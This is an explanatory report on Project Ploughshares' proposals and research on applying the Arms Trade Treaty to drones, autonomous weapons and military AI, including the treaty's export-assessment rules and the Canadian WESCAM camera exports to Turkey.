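# Project Ploughshares on applying the Arms Trade Treaty to autonomous and AI-enabled weapons

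## What does the Arms Trade Treaty require, and who is Project Ploughshares?

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), in force since December 2014, sets international rules for moving conventional arms from one country to another. It lists weapons such as tanks, warships and rifles, but does not mention artificial intelligence. Armed forces now also buy drones, weapons that use AI to recognise targets, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, has asked whether the treaty could help control the spread of such weapons.

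Project Ploughshares describes itself as an independent research institute and advocacy organisation. It began in 1976 and a year later became a project of the Canadian Council of Churches, which still runs it as an operating division. The Council's *Project Ploughshares* lists the Anglican, United and Presbyterian churches, the Quakers and the Mennonite Central Committee among the institute's sponsors, though individual donors supply its core funding. Its staff work from Conrad Grebel University College, on the University of Waterloo campus in Ontario.

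Project Ploughshares runs separate programmes on the arms trade and on emerging technology and AI, alongside others on nuclear weapons, space, and climate and security. Branka Marijan, a senior researcher, leads the work on emerging military technologies, including autonomous weapons, and follows disarmament meetings at the United Nations, according to the University of Waterloo's *Branka Marijan*. Kelsey Gallagher, also a senior researcher, studies conventional arms controls and monitors Canada's weapons exports and where they turn up in conflicts. The institute's strategic plan for 2023–27 connects the two fields by proposing to reuse the humanitarian case that campaigners made for the ATT in campaigns to control or ban drones and autonomous weapons. This proposal does not settle whether the treaty itself should cover those weapons.

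### What the treaty covers

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April 2013, after two diplomatic conferences failed to agree on a draft by consensus. The vote was 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. North Korea, Iran and Syria voted against it, and the abstainers included China, Russia and India, according to the news agency IPS's *US Takes Back Signature on Arms Trade Treaty* (2019).

Article 2(1) of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) lists eight categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons (including rifles).

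Whether these reach autonomous weapons or software depends on the descriptions behind each category, which are older than most of the technology.

The treaty uses "transfer" for five activities, but defines none of them: export, import, transit, trans-shipment (moving goods from one carrier to another on the way) and brokering. Switzerland, Liechtenstein and New Zealand therefore filed declarations, which the Dutch government's *The Arms Trade Treaty* reproduces, stating that they count gifts, loans and leases as well as sales. Article 2(3) makes one exception, for arms that a state moves abroad for its own use and continues to own, such as tanks shipped to an exercise.

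Articles 3 and 4 extend part of the treaty beyond complete weapons. Article 3 covers ammunition and munitions that the eight kinds of weapon fire, launch or deliver. Article 4 covers parts and components, but only where the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of the eight. A crated kit for an armoured vehicle plainly fits that wording, but it is much less clear that a single gearbox does. States must control exports of both munitions and parts, and apply the same tests to them as to finished weapons. The articles on import, brokering, diversion and annual reporting mention only the eight categories, so the treaty requires less documentation for a shipment of shells than for a shipment of howitzers.

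Article 5 requires each state party (a country legally bound by the treaty) to maintain a national control system to implement the treaty. In practice, this means legislation, officials who decide on licences, and some means of enforcement. The system must include a national control list of items whose transfer needs permission. Countries may write their own definitions for the treaty's first seven weapon categories, but these must cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting system, described when the treaty entered into force. For small arms, other UN documents set the minimum.

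Article 5(3) encourages countries to go further and apply the treaty to "the broadest range of conventional arms". The ATT Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, notes in *Arms Trade Treaty* that states often refer to the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group. That list has 22 main entries for items designed for military use. A state party must give its own control list to the Secretariat, which passes it to the other parties. Publishing the list is optional.

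### An armoured vehicle goes abroad

Suppose a manufacturer in a state party asks its government for permission to sell a hundred armoured combat vehicles to the army of another country. The vehicles belong to the second of the eight categories, so the treaty applies. Officials begin with Article 6, which contains three prohibitions:

1. The sale would break a binding measure of the UN Security Council, such as an arms embargo.
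2. The sale would break another international agreement to which the exporting country belongs, particularly one on arms transfers or trafficking.
3. The government knows, when it decides, that the buyer would use the vehicles for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed against civilians or certain other war crimes.

If any of these is true, the government must refuse, whatever the buyer promises and whatever the strategic value of the sale. The word "knowledge" is difficult to apply because a government can rarely be certain what a foreign army will do next year. Switzerland and Liechtenstein have declared that reliable information giving substantial grounds for belief is enough. On that reading, credible reports that the receiving brigade is shelling villages would require the government to refuse. A government that insisted on something closer to certainty could still move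 on to the next stage.

That stage is the export assessment in Article 7. Officials must assess the potential that the vehicles "would contribute to or undermine peace and security". They must also assess whether the buyer could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) or human rights law, or an offence under terrorism or organised crime treaties that bind the exporter. Under Article 7(4), they must also consider the risk of serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children. Governments must make this assessment objectively and without discriminating between buyers, using relevant information, including what the importing state provides.

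The officials then consider whether anything would reduce the danger. The treaty's examples are confidence-building measures and programmes that the two governments agree on, which might include training for the crews. If the government still finds an "overriding risk" of any one of the negative consequences, it must refuse the licence. Article 7 lets the sale go ahead if the risk is lower than that.

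The treaty requires officials to consider anything the vehicles *could* be used for, but it doesn't define the "overriding" risk at which they must refuse the sale. Switzerland and Liechtenstein take the word to mean that harm is more likely than not even after the precautions have had their expected effect. New Zealand has declared that it will refuse where there is a "substantial" risk. Canada wrote the same word into its law because "overriding risk" is not a term in Canadian law, according to the Government of Canada's *Deposition of Canada’s instrument of accession to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019). These readings can lead to different decisions about the same vehicles. If officials put the chance of serious abuse at one in three, the Swiss test permits the sale, while a government applying New Zealand's test could well have to stop it.

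The exporting government makes the finding itself, and others may strongly disagree with it. The Canadian government reviewed its arms deal with Saudi Arabia and considered it consistent with the treaty. Amnesty International and Project Ploughshares replied in a joint report, *No Credible Evidence*, that the assessment was "fundamentally flawed" because it misread or ignored central parts of the treaty. The ATT does not require such disagreements to go before an international judge. Under Article 19, states settle disputes by mutual consent. The annual Conference of States Parties (CSP) reviews how the treaty is working and considers questions of interpretation, but Article 17 does not give it the job of approving or overturning individual licences. Disagreements can also reach domestic courts. When the White House explained in 2019 why it was rejecting the treaty, it complained that organisations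 had sued the United Kingdom under it over arms for Saudi Arabia.

Before the vehicles leave, the exporter must also assess the risk of diversion under Article 11. Diversion happens when arms reach the illicit market or an unauthorised user. Even if the buyer's army is well behaved, its depots may be badly guarded. The exporting government might examine the companies involved, ask for certificates naming the final user, or refuse the licence. Unlike an overriding risk under Article 7, a finding that diversion is likely does not automatically require refusal, because Article 11 lists refusal as one possible measure "where appropriate". Every state involved in the transfer, including those the shipment passes through, must also take measures against diversion.

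A state party must keep its export records for at least ten years. Article 13 also requires it to report by 31 May each year on the previous year's authorised or actual exports and imports in the eight categories. The report may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. A new party must also submit an initial report on its laws and control list within its first year. Not all states comply. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, told the parties in August that 94 of the 116 states required to submit an initial report had done so, and that the reporting rate for the latest annual reports was 61 per cent. Of the initial reports, 23 were not public. An outsider would often find little information about how a government applied Article 7 to a sale of a hundred armoured vehicles.

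### Controlling transfers and controlling use

All of these duties apply when a weapon moves between countries. The treaty does not regulate what a state may invent, test or manufacture, and it does not ban any type of weapon. A government that develops an armed drone for its own air force does not have to carry out an assessment under the ATT, no matter how much of the targeting is done by software. If it later sells the drone abroad, and the drone falls within one of the treaty's categories, Articles 6 and 7 apply to the sale.

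The treaty requires the exporting state to assess, before it authorises an export, what the buyer is likely to do with the arms. It requires little after delivery. The ATT Secretariat acknowledges that the treaty does not explicitly require any control over exported arms once they have arrived. If the buyer's army uses its new vehicles against protesters two years later, Article 7(7) encourages the exporting state to reassess the authorisation but does not oblige it to. A reassessment could still matter where deliveries run over several years, because the exporting state can stop the remaining ones, but it does not affect the vehicles already delivered.

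Rules on how weapons are used have to come from outside the ATT. International humanitarian law already governs how armed forces choose and attack targets, whatever weapon they use and wherever they got it. States have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A rule requiring a human decision before each attack would belong in that kind of agreement. Before a weapon is transferred, the ATT requires the government to consider who is getting it and what they will probably do with it, and in some cases to refuse the transfer.

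### Which exporters are bound

By late August 2026 the treaty had 118 states parties. Another 25 states had signed without becoming parties, and 52 had done neither, according to *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026). Ecuador became the newest party in May 2026. In Europe, 93 per cent of states are parties, compared with 23 per cent in Asia.

The treaty status of the large exporters matters more than the number of states that have joined. The table lists each large exporter's status beside its share of exports, taken from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The shares are based on the volume of major arms, a category that excludes most small arms.

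| Exporter | Share of world exports, 2021–25 | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | Signed in 2013; announced in 2019 that it will not join |
| France | 9.8% | Party since 2014 |
| Russia | 6.8% | Has not signed |
| Germany | 5.7% | Party since 2014 |
| China | 5.6% | Party since 2020 |
| Italy | 5.1% | Party since 2014 |
| Israel | 4.4% | Signed in 2014; has not ratified |
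| Turkey | 1.8% | Signed in 2013; has not ratified |
| Canada | 0.7% | Party since 2019 |

The treaty's parties account for about 43 per cent of the arms trade, and the United States accounts for nearly as much. President Trump announced in April 2019 that the United States would withdraw its signature, and that July the country told the UN in a letter that it had no legal obligations arising from its signature. The White House argued that American export controls were already the "gold standard" and that the treaty threatened gun rights, although the treaty does not regulate sales inside a country. China abstained from the 2013 vote on the treaty but joined it in 2020.

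The gap may be wider for drones than in these totals. George and colleagues identify five countries that supplied Sudan's armed forces with armed drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft in 2021–25: Belarus, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. None is a party to the ATT, so none had to carry out an Article 7 assessment.

Canada deposited its instrument of accession on 19 June 2019 and became a state party on 17 September. Cesar Jaramillo, then executive director of Project Ploughshares, called the step "welcome and long-overdue" in a comment published at the time by Control Arms, the international coalition that campaigned for the treaty. He added that joining would not by itself make Canada's arms trade more rigorous or transparent. Canadian law goes well beyond the treaty's minimum in applying the Article 7 criteria to the military and strategic goods and technology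 on the country's Export Control List, as well as to complete weapons. This matters for drones because their sensitive parts are often exported separately. Gallagher's report *Killer Optics* examined Canadian-made imaging and targeting sensors that Turkey used in its drone operations. According to the University of Waterloo's *Advocacy Research Changes Canadian Arms Export Policy*, Gallagher could argue under Canada's own test that exporting the sensors posed a "substantial risk" of facilitating violations of human rights and humanitarian law, even though they are not weapons in any of the treaty's eight categories.

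## What has Project Ploughshares proposed, and why?

Marijan raised the idea of amending the ATT in Project Ploughshares' *New export regime needed for drones*, a short article from 5 August 2020. The article discusses drones in general and mentions neither AI nor autonomy. Marijan was responding to a change in how the United States applied the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries that limits exports of missiles and large drones.

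### Why the old export rules no longer worked for drones

The G7 countries founded the MTCR in 1987, mainly to limit the spread of missiles and other systems that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. It has no legal force, but its members agreed to tightly control exports of Category I systems, which include missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States therefore sold armed drones of this class only to traditional allies such as Britain, France and Italy.

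In the summer of 2020, the Trump administration decided to reinterpret the rules. *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (Kimball, 2020) reported that the administration planned to act unilaterally, presumably to let American companies sell to governments that it had previously turned away. The new policy eased restrictions on large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour, including the Reaper, an armed drone, and the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone. American officials had tried to change the rules within the MTCR, which needs consensus, and they blamed Russia for blocking them. Marijan also saw the influence of two manufacturers, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman, which had pressed for looser rules so that they could compete in a market dominated by China.

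Marijan nevertheless agreed with the American government that the regime no longer fitted the market. Turkey is a member, but it designed its Bayraktar drone to fall into the less restricted Category II and went on exporting drones to countries in crisis, such as Libya. China, which is outside the regime, had at least ostensibly agreed to follow the original guidelines but still sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia. Israel had a similar arrangement and sold drones to India. According to the *Drone Databook* figures in the Project Ploughshares article, 102 countries owned 30,000 military drones by March 2020, and 35 of those countries had heavy armed drones. The number of countries operating military drones had grown by 58 per cent in a decade.

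Marijan credited the MTCR with reducing exports of large drones for many years. But according to *uncrewed military systems*, a unit of an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, American limits created an opening for Chinese sellers, and Turkey built its own drone industry after it failed to obtain American models. This supports Marijan's view that any new rules should be global. If only some suppliers hold back, buyers can go to the others or make drones themselves.

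### Where the Arms Trade Treaty comes in

Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had suggested that the MTCR might exempt drones, as it already exempts crewed aircraft. An exemption could preserve the regime for missiles, but it would leave drone exports without special limits. Marijan argued that drones are not missiles and need rules of their own. She thought a new agreement unlikely in the political conditions of 2020 and advised governments to begin by consulting like-minded states.

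Marijan left open whether the agreement would be a standalone regime or an addition to an existing one, and wrote that an amendment to the ATT "could be one possible venue". She cited Rachel Stohl and Shannon Dick of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, who held that the treaty implicitly covers armed drones. Stohl and Dick also wanted more thought about whether the ATT route would be enough and how to keep up with changes in technology. In the Project Ploughshares article, Marijan did not draft an amendment, say which part of the treaty it would change, or choose it over a standalone regime. Whether drones need an amendment depends on whether the treaty's existing categories already cover them.

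The ATT does address Marijan's complaint in one respect. She objected to the Turkish and Chinese sales because of where the drones went, but the MTCR's threshold is based only on an aircraft's payload and range. An export assessment under Article 7 of the ATT would require the seller to consider what forces in Libya or Saudi Arabia were likely to do with the drones, whatever their size.

The ATT's limited membership is a serious weakness. Marijan named the United States, Turkey, China and Israel as drone exporters whose conduct showed that the MTCR was failing, and of these only China has joined the ATT.

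Marijan's last argument concerned Canada, which did not export complete drones but supplied components and technology for drones used around the world. She wrote that a global regime would ensure that Canada could review those exports to see whether they contributed to humanitarian crises and human rights abuses. Canada could do this under its own law. The stronger reason for common rules, which Marijan did not state, is that without them a buyer refused a Canadian part could order a similar one from another country. Seven weeks later, Project Ploughshares published *Killer Optics*, Gallagher's report on one such export.

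Marijan turned to autonomy that November in Project Ploughshares' *The third drone age* (2020). She described drones that were starting to do more without a human operator, including loitering munitions, which carry a built-in warhead and destroy themselves when they strike. The Turkish company STM was about to deliver 500 of its Kargu model to the Turkish military, and its chief executive had reportedly said they had facial recognition. Marijan also described swarms of drones that communicate with one another to adjust their behaviour. She thought these developments blurred the accepted line between autonomous weapons and drones whose targets a person chooses.

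She asked for regulation of both the use and the export of drones, including commercial components and the technology needed to run them. Commercial components matter because drug cartels and Islamic State had for years adapted drones that anyone could buy without going through military export procedures. The article again criticises the MTCR as incomplete and unenforceable, but it does not mention the ATT.

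### Lessons from the treaty's history

Marijan returned to the ATT in *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a March 2022 Project Ploughshares report that she wrote with her colleague Jessica West and a former intern, Emily Standfield. The Canadian defence department funded it. They examined how states had negotiated earlier agreements, including the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons, and what campaigners on AI, cyber and space weapons could learn from those negotiations. They treated the ATT as a precedent and did not propose to extend it.

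One lesson the authors drew from the ATT was patience. They traced the treaty back to a 1978 UN General Assembly resolution that pointed to the need for negotiations on arms transfers. In 1997 a group of Nobel peace laureates, led by the former Costa Rican president Óscar Arias, proposed an international code of conduct. A less ambitious draft convention followed in 2000, and in 2006 the General Assembly set up a group of experts to study whether a treaty was feasible. The treaty was adopted 35 years after the first resolution. The authors found this encouraging and argued that more governments had at least learned about autonomous weapons through the stalled talks on them. But they also wanted states to prevent harmful uses of new technology before those uses became established, and 35 years is a very long time in AI. The clearest example they found of a successful preventive ban was the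 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which covers a much narrower technology.

The Project Ploughshares report gives civil society much of the credit for the Arms Trade Treaty. In 2003 Amnesty International, Oxfam, a network of small-arms campaigners and more than 100 other groups formed Control Arms. They collected photographs of people around the world for a petition called Million Faces, which they presented to the UN Secretary-General in 2006. That July seven countries, including Costa Rica, Kenya and the United Kingdom, put forward the resolution that led to the expert group. The report concludes that organised campaigners and sympathetic governments could make progress together even when major powers resisted.

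The authors thought the petition worked because it made people think about the victims of the arms trade. Campaigners on AI have a harder task because the harm is often less direct and less visible. It is easier to photograph what a rifle did to someone than to show how a computer's recommendation affected an officer's choice of target. The authors suggested appealing to human dignity instead, on the grounds that people should not hand decisions about human life to machines.

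They also saw the ATT as a warning about compromise. Its negotiators wanted the support of the large arms exporters, and many critics thought this left the treaty with no enforcement body and with loopholes in its wording. The authors gave "substantial risk" as an example, although that is Canada's wording, not the treaty's. The concessions did not gain the support of the largest exporter, the United States. The authors therefore wanted campaigners to put more effort into implementation once states had agreed a text, through reporting, consultations and shared data as well as physical inspections.

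AI poses a further problem that the ATT's negotiators did not face to the same degree. The Project Ploughshares authors point out that many new technologies are not weapons in themselves. Armed forces can use AI to choose targets, but also to run supply lines, sort communications or carry out cyberattacks, and civilians use much of the same technology. The authors thought banning such technology was neither feasible nor desirable, and preferred to restrict particular applications, targets and effects, such as the use of AI to select and attack people. They took the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model because it defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so the definition also covers newly invented chemicals.

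This advice fits Article 7 of the ATT, which is already about use, better than it fits Articles 2 to 4, which list the only hardware that Article 7 covers. A program that analyses surveillance pictures could lead to many deaths without resembling anything on that list. The authors included export controls among the tools of arms control, but they expected no single tool to be enough.

### Arms exports and AI on separate tracks

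The institute's later publications mostly deal with the ATT and military AI separately, even when they cover both. Jaramillo, West and colleagues (2022), including Marijan and Gallagher, listed tasks for the Canadian government on each subject in *Restoring Canada's Arms Control and Disarmament Credentials*. On the arms trade, they complained that most Canadian military exports to the United States needed no ordinary permit, and that the defence department considered itself free to sell or donate surplus equipment outside the controls. On new technology, they asked for a ban on autonomous weapons and a clear national policy on military AI. They did not suggest using the ATT to address either autonomous weapons or military AI.

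The same separation appears in the winter 2024 issue of Project Ploughshares' quarterly, *The Ploughshares Monitor*. Gallagher argued that ATT meetings spent too much time on procedure and too little on controversial arms deals. He proposed special sessions, a new working group or a standing agenda item on Articles 6 and 7, along with a formal mechanism for reviewing the annual conferences. None of his suggestions concerns AI, though a standing item on Articles 6 and 7 would give governments somewhere to discuss a particular sale of AI-enabled weapons.

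Elsewhere in that issue, Marijan and Adam Ladha, an intern, wrote about the technology behind such weapons. They cited findings that Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone depended on electronics from American companies, including Nvidia and Intel. They also described how Dutch export controls had stopped ASML from selling chip-making machinery to Chinese firms. These cases show that governments can use export controls to influence military AI without invoking the ATT. Marijan and Ladha called for more international dialogue and regulation but did not say which agreement should cover chips.

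Project Ploughshares sent the UN Secretary-General a submission on autonomous weapons in May 2024 and another on military AI in April 2025. The later one, *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), urged states to adopt export controls and technology impact assessments for AI with both civilian and military uses, because armed forces might adopt civilian technology without proper testing and armed groups might obtain it and attack civilians. The second concern resembles the one behind the ATT's provisions on diversion, but the submission does not refer to the treaty.

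By 2026 Gallagher was more concerned that Canada would weaken its existing controls. The government's Defence Industrial Strategy, published that February, aims to raise arms exports by 50 per cent. In the summer 2026 issue of *The Ploughshares Monitor*, he calculated that annual exports could exceed C$10 billion in peak years. The latest annual figure was C$2.5 billion, excluding sales to the United States, which an industry association had put at up to C$4.4 billion in 2022. Export controls appear in the strategy only briefly, in connection with faster approvals. Gallagher wanted the government to strengthen the permit system, Canada's main means of carrying out the ATT, before exports grew.

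Neither Gallagher nor Marijan seems to have developed the 2020 idea of an amendment, which remains a minor part of the institute's work. In the spring 2026 issue of *The Ploughshares Monitor*, Marijan wrote about AI in military command and asked middle powers such as Canada to help shape norms, confidence-building measures and governance frameworks. She discussed how commanders use AI, but not how they acquire it.

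### A new treaty on autonomous weapons

The institute has argued much more consistently for a new treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2019, the Canadian foreign minister's official instructions included advancing international efforts towards a ban. In January 2021, Marijan complained in Project Ploughshares' *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons* that the minister and officials had done nothing visible about it in the year since the instructions. A later foreign minister's instructions did not include this goal. In the summer of 2022, Marijan reported in Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* that Canada was still silent at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

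She gave her fullest account of what the treaty should contain in the winter 2024 Project Ploughshares quarterly. She wanted a legally binding agreement that would prohibit systems that are under too little human control or pose a serious risk to civilians, and regulate others. The standard for control is usually called "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase, and the researcher Heather Roff took it to require predictable technology, transparent systems, well-informed users, time for a person to intervene, and accountability for the result.

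Marijan also reported the objections. American officials fear that mandatory human checks would slow their forces down, and many in the West doubt that China and Russia would follow the rules. Roff herself now worries that people interpret the phrase as physical control, and might prefer an older, more destructive weapon simply because someone presses a button. The United States proposed "appropriate care" as an alternative. Marijan thought this too vague without further limits on what commanders may delegate to a machine, but she would accept a different term if the final agreement was binding.

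Such an agreement could itself restrict transfers, as the 1997 landmine treaty does by prohibiting the transfer of anti-personnel mines along with their use, production and stockpiling. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had similar terms, its members could not export a prohibited system, regardless of the buyer's conduct. For countries in both treaties, Article 6 of the ATT would give a further reason to refuse, provided that the weapon fell within the ATT's scope.

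Export assessments would matter more for weapons that the new treaty allowed under conditions. Suppose it permitted an autonomous weapon on the condition that it attack only military vehicles in places without civilians. A company could lawfully sell that weapon, but civilians' safety would depend on whether the buyer respected those limits. The new treaty would bind the buyer only if the buyer's country had joined it, while an ATT export assessment would cover the buyer's likely conduct in either case.

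Some AI systems could fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares' 2025 submission discusses Lavender and Gospel, two programs that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets. Because a person must approve each target, a rule about weapons that attack without human intervention might not apply to them. The institute warned that approval could become a formality, and it asked states for norms, regulations and better training for operators. It did not recommend that exporters assess the risk before they sell such software.

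### The recommendations by date

The table lists the institute's recommendations on arms transfers, autonomous weapons and military AI.

| Date | Recommended step | Addressee | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Prepare a global export regime for drones, either standalone or added to an existing agreement, possibly by amending the ATT | All states | Other export controls, with the ATT as one option |
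| November 2020 | Regulate the use and export of drones, including commercial components | All states | Other export controls |
| January 2021 | Include a ban on autonomous weapons in work on responsible AI | Canada | New treaty |
| January 2022 | Write Articles 6, 7 and 11 fully into law and define "substantial risk" | Canada | ATT |
| January 2022 | Revoke export permits for countries fighting in Yemen | Canada | ATT |
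| January 2022 | Close the gaps for exports to the United States and apply the same licensing rules to every government body | Canada | ATT |
| January 2022 | Check arms after delivery, and set up a parliamentary subcommittee and an expert panel on exports | Canada | ATT |
| January 2022 | Support a ban on weapons without meaningful human control, outside the existing talks if they remain deadlocked, and host a conference | Canada | New treaty |
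| January 2022 | Publish a policy on military AI and convene expert advisers | Canada | National policy |
| March 2022 | Restrict particular uses of AI and other new technology, and develop rules for peaceful use | All states | New treaties and norms |
| November 2024 | Take a leading role in securing a binding agreement on human control | Canada | New treaty |
| Winter 2024 | Discuss controversial transfers, protect meeting time and create a review mechanism | ATT states parties | ATT |
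| Winter 2024 | Connect ATT reporting with the UN Register and help states that fail to report | ATT Secretariat | ATT |
| Winter 2024 | Agree a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations | All states | New treaty |
| April 2025 | Adopt export controls and impact assessments for dual-use AI | All states | Other export controls |
| Spring 2026 | Help shape norms and governance frameworks that preserve human judgement in military decisions | Canada and other middle powers | Norms on military AI |
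| Summer 2026 | Strengthen export controls before expanding arms sales | Canada | ATT |

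## Could the treaty cover autonomous weapons and AI software as it stands?

The ATT sorts weapons by what they are built to do and, in some cases, by size or armament. None of its eight categories depends on whether a person or software chooses the target. A combat aircraft given software that selects targets on its own is still a combat aircraft, and a state party must still assess its export. It is harder to determine whether the treaty covers machines that never fitted a category well, or the parts and software that make a weapon autonomous.

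### Definitions fixed in December 2014

For every category except small arms, Article 5(3) takes the minimum definition from the UN Register as it stood on 24 December 2014, when the treaty entered into force. On that day, the Register's description of combat aircraft did not mention drones.

Government experts review the Register about every three years, and by then they had discussed drones several times. In 2006 they decided that the combat aircraft category already covered unmanned versions of combat aircraft and other unmanned aircraft that met the existing definition, "but not specially designed UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles). The 2013 group considered armed drones covered and asked countries to report them as combat aircraft or attack helicopters. But Holtom (2021) points out in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute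 (SIPRI), that the group only offered possible new descriptions and left the official ones unchanged. The experts did not write unmanned aircraft into the combat aircraft category until 2016, after the ATT's minimum was fixed.

*Futureproofing Is Never Complete*, a working paper by Bolton and Zwijnenburg (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued that the Register included unmanned weapons because nothing in it excluded them. It also argued that the 2013 experts' descriptions should bind the ATT's parties, since the group was authoritative and included all the major exporters. The second argument goes too far, because the group recommended a way of reporting and did not change the Register's definitions.

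*The Arms Trade Treaty and Drones* (Stohl and Dick, 2018) concluded that the treaty "implicitly" applies to drones, and gave examples of governments reporting drone transfers. Britain reported to the Register in 2007 that it had imported two Reapers. In their ATT reports, Italy listed one authorised export of an unmanned aircraft in each of 2016 and 2017, and Belgium listed exports to Britain worth about €10.5 million. The ATT reporting form has separate lines for manned and unmanned aircraft.

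The argument that the treaty covers large armed drones is stronger than the argument against it. The 2013 experts gave their view before the treaty took effect, and several parties have reported drones under it since, although Stohl and Dick found that states disagreed about what they had to report and that it was unclear how to treat drones that a buyer could arm later. However, the Reaper was designed as a drone from the start, so the 2006 experts' exception could exclude it. A discussion paper at the 2012 treaty negotiations said that weapons could be "manned or unmanned", but those words are not in the final text. The 2016 rewrite might also suggest that the older description was too narrow, and Holtom notes that some could now read the ATT's minimum as lower than the Register's.

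Other machines fit the categories less well. Bolton and Zwijnenburg described the iRobot 710 Warrior, a remote-controlled ground robot that can carry a shotgun or a grenade launcher. It is too light and lacks the gun to count as a tank, and it does not carry infantry, which the Register's definition requires of most armoured combat vehicles. A seller could also ship the weapon attachments separately. The Register's warship category does not require a crew, but it excludes vessels under 500 tonnes (the threshold since 2006) unless they carry longer-range missiles or torpedoes. That rules out most small robotic boats, although a machine gun mounted on one would count as a light weapon.

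The Register's experts focused mainly on whether a weapon had a crew. In 2019 they said that countries should report unmanned arms with the characteristics of any existing category, and they noted the separate debate on autonomous weapons. A drone that a pilot flies remotely and a drone that selects its own targets are both unmanned, so this approach puts them in the same category.

### An armed drone that chooses its own targets

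Suppose a company in a state party exports a Reaper-sized drone with software that recognises vehicles and attacks them without human approval. The drone is a combat aircraft under Article 2(1), so the prohibitions in Article 6, the export assessment in Article 7, and the duties on diversion and reporting all apply.

A smaller drone that destroys itself on impact is harder to classify. Bolton and Zwijnenburg gave the example of the Switchblade, a miniature aircraft launched from a tube, which a manufacturer might prefer to call a munition. If it is a munition that a listed weapon launches, Article 3 applies. The exporting government must still carry out the Article 7 assessment, but it need not report the sale or take the measures against diversion that Article 11 requires for complete weapons.

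Article 7 does not mention autonomy, but it requires officials to consider whether the buyer could use the drone to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian law. They could reasonably ask how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one and whether an operator can call off an attack, but the treaty does not specifically require them to.

It may also be hard to say what counts as a violation when no person chose the victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that people cannot fully predict or explain these systems' choices, and that criminal law depends on human intent behind a particular attack. An exporting government might therefore expect civilian deaths and still doubt that they would amount to war crimes. That doubt matters for the absolute ban in Article 6. Article 7 is broader. Castellanos-Jankiewicz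 notes that humanitarian law also requires attackers to verify their targets, and a buyer who cannot do so may break that rule without intending to kill civilians.

### Canadian cameras on Turkish drones

*Killer Optics* (Gallagher, 2020), Project Ploughshares' best-known investigation of drone exports, is about components, not AI. It traced cameras made by L3Harris WESCAM in Burlington, Ontario, to Turkish drones that had been used in combat in Syria, Iraq and Libya. The MX-15D camera system weighs about 49 kilograms and combines day, night and infrared cameras with a laser that marks a target for guided bombs and missiles. It sends live video to a human operator.

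Gallagher compared airstrike videos published by the Turkish government with WESCAM's footage of a Californian sheriff's office monitoring social distancing, and found that the on-screen text and dials had the same layout. Canadian military exports to Turkey had risen from C$4.2 million in 2016 to C$152.4 million in 2019, and he believed most of the increase came from WESCAM's cameras. Canada had stopped issuing new permits in October 2019, after Turkey invaded north-eastern Syria, but the media reported in June 2020 that it had made an exception for WESCAM. Turkish embassy officials called the Project Ploughshares report's allegations "completely false", according to Radio Canada International's *Canadian NGO calls for halt of exports of military drone sensor* (2020).

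The institute released the report on 22 September 2020. A week later, according to Project Ploughshares' *The making of Killer Optics* (2020), news emerged that Turkish drones with WESCAM cameras were attacking Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting over. Canadian media were covering the allegations by 29 September, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *FAAE Committee Report*, and on 5 October the foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, suspended the relevant permits and ordered a review.

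In its *Final report*, Global Affairs Canada said it had found credible evidence that drones with Canadian cameras had been used in Nagorno-Karabakh and most likely in Syria and Libya too. Armenian officials had published a picture of a serial number from a drone's wreckage. WESCAM told the department that it had delivered a camera with that number in September 2020, under a permit that named the Turkish navy as the final user.

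Baykar, the drone's manufacturer, had promised not to "divert, re-export or transfer" the cameras. The department decided that Baykar had kept this promise even if Baykar itself had sold the drones to Azerbaijan, because building the camera into a drone had produced a "new good". Officials were less sure that the Turkish government had kept a similar assurance, which it gave about five months before the drones went to Azerbaijan. A promise not to transfer a part therefore offers little protection against diversion unless it also covers the finished weapon.

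The department also concluded that there was no "substantial risk" that Canadian exports would be used for serious violations of humanitarian law, although Gallagher had found such a risk under the same test. Officials required the risk to be direct and foreseeable for the specific item. Canadian law allows a minister to refuse a permit even without finding a substantial risk. Marc Garneau, by then foreign minister, announced the cancellation on 12 April 2021 in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement from Minister Garneau to announce the cancellation of export permits* (2021). Project Ploughshares' *5 lessons from the cancellation of Canadian arms exports to Turkey* (2021) reports that the decision affected 29 permits and attributes it to evidence that Turkey had diverted the cameras to Nagorno-Karabakh. Project Ploughshares' *Canada again shipping UAV sensors to Türkiye* has since reported renewed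 shipments.

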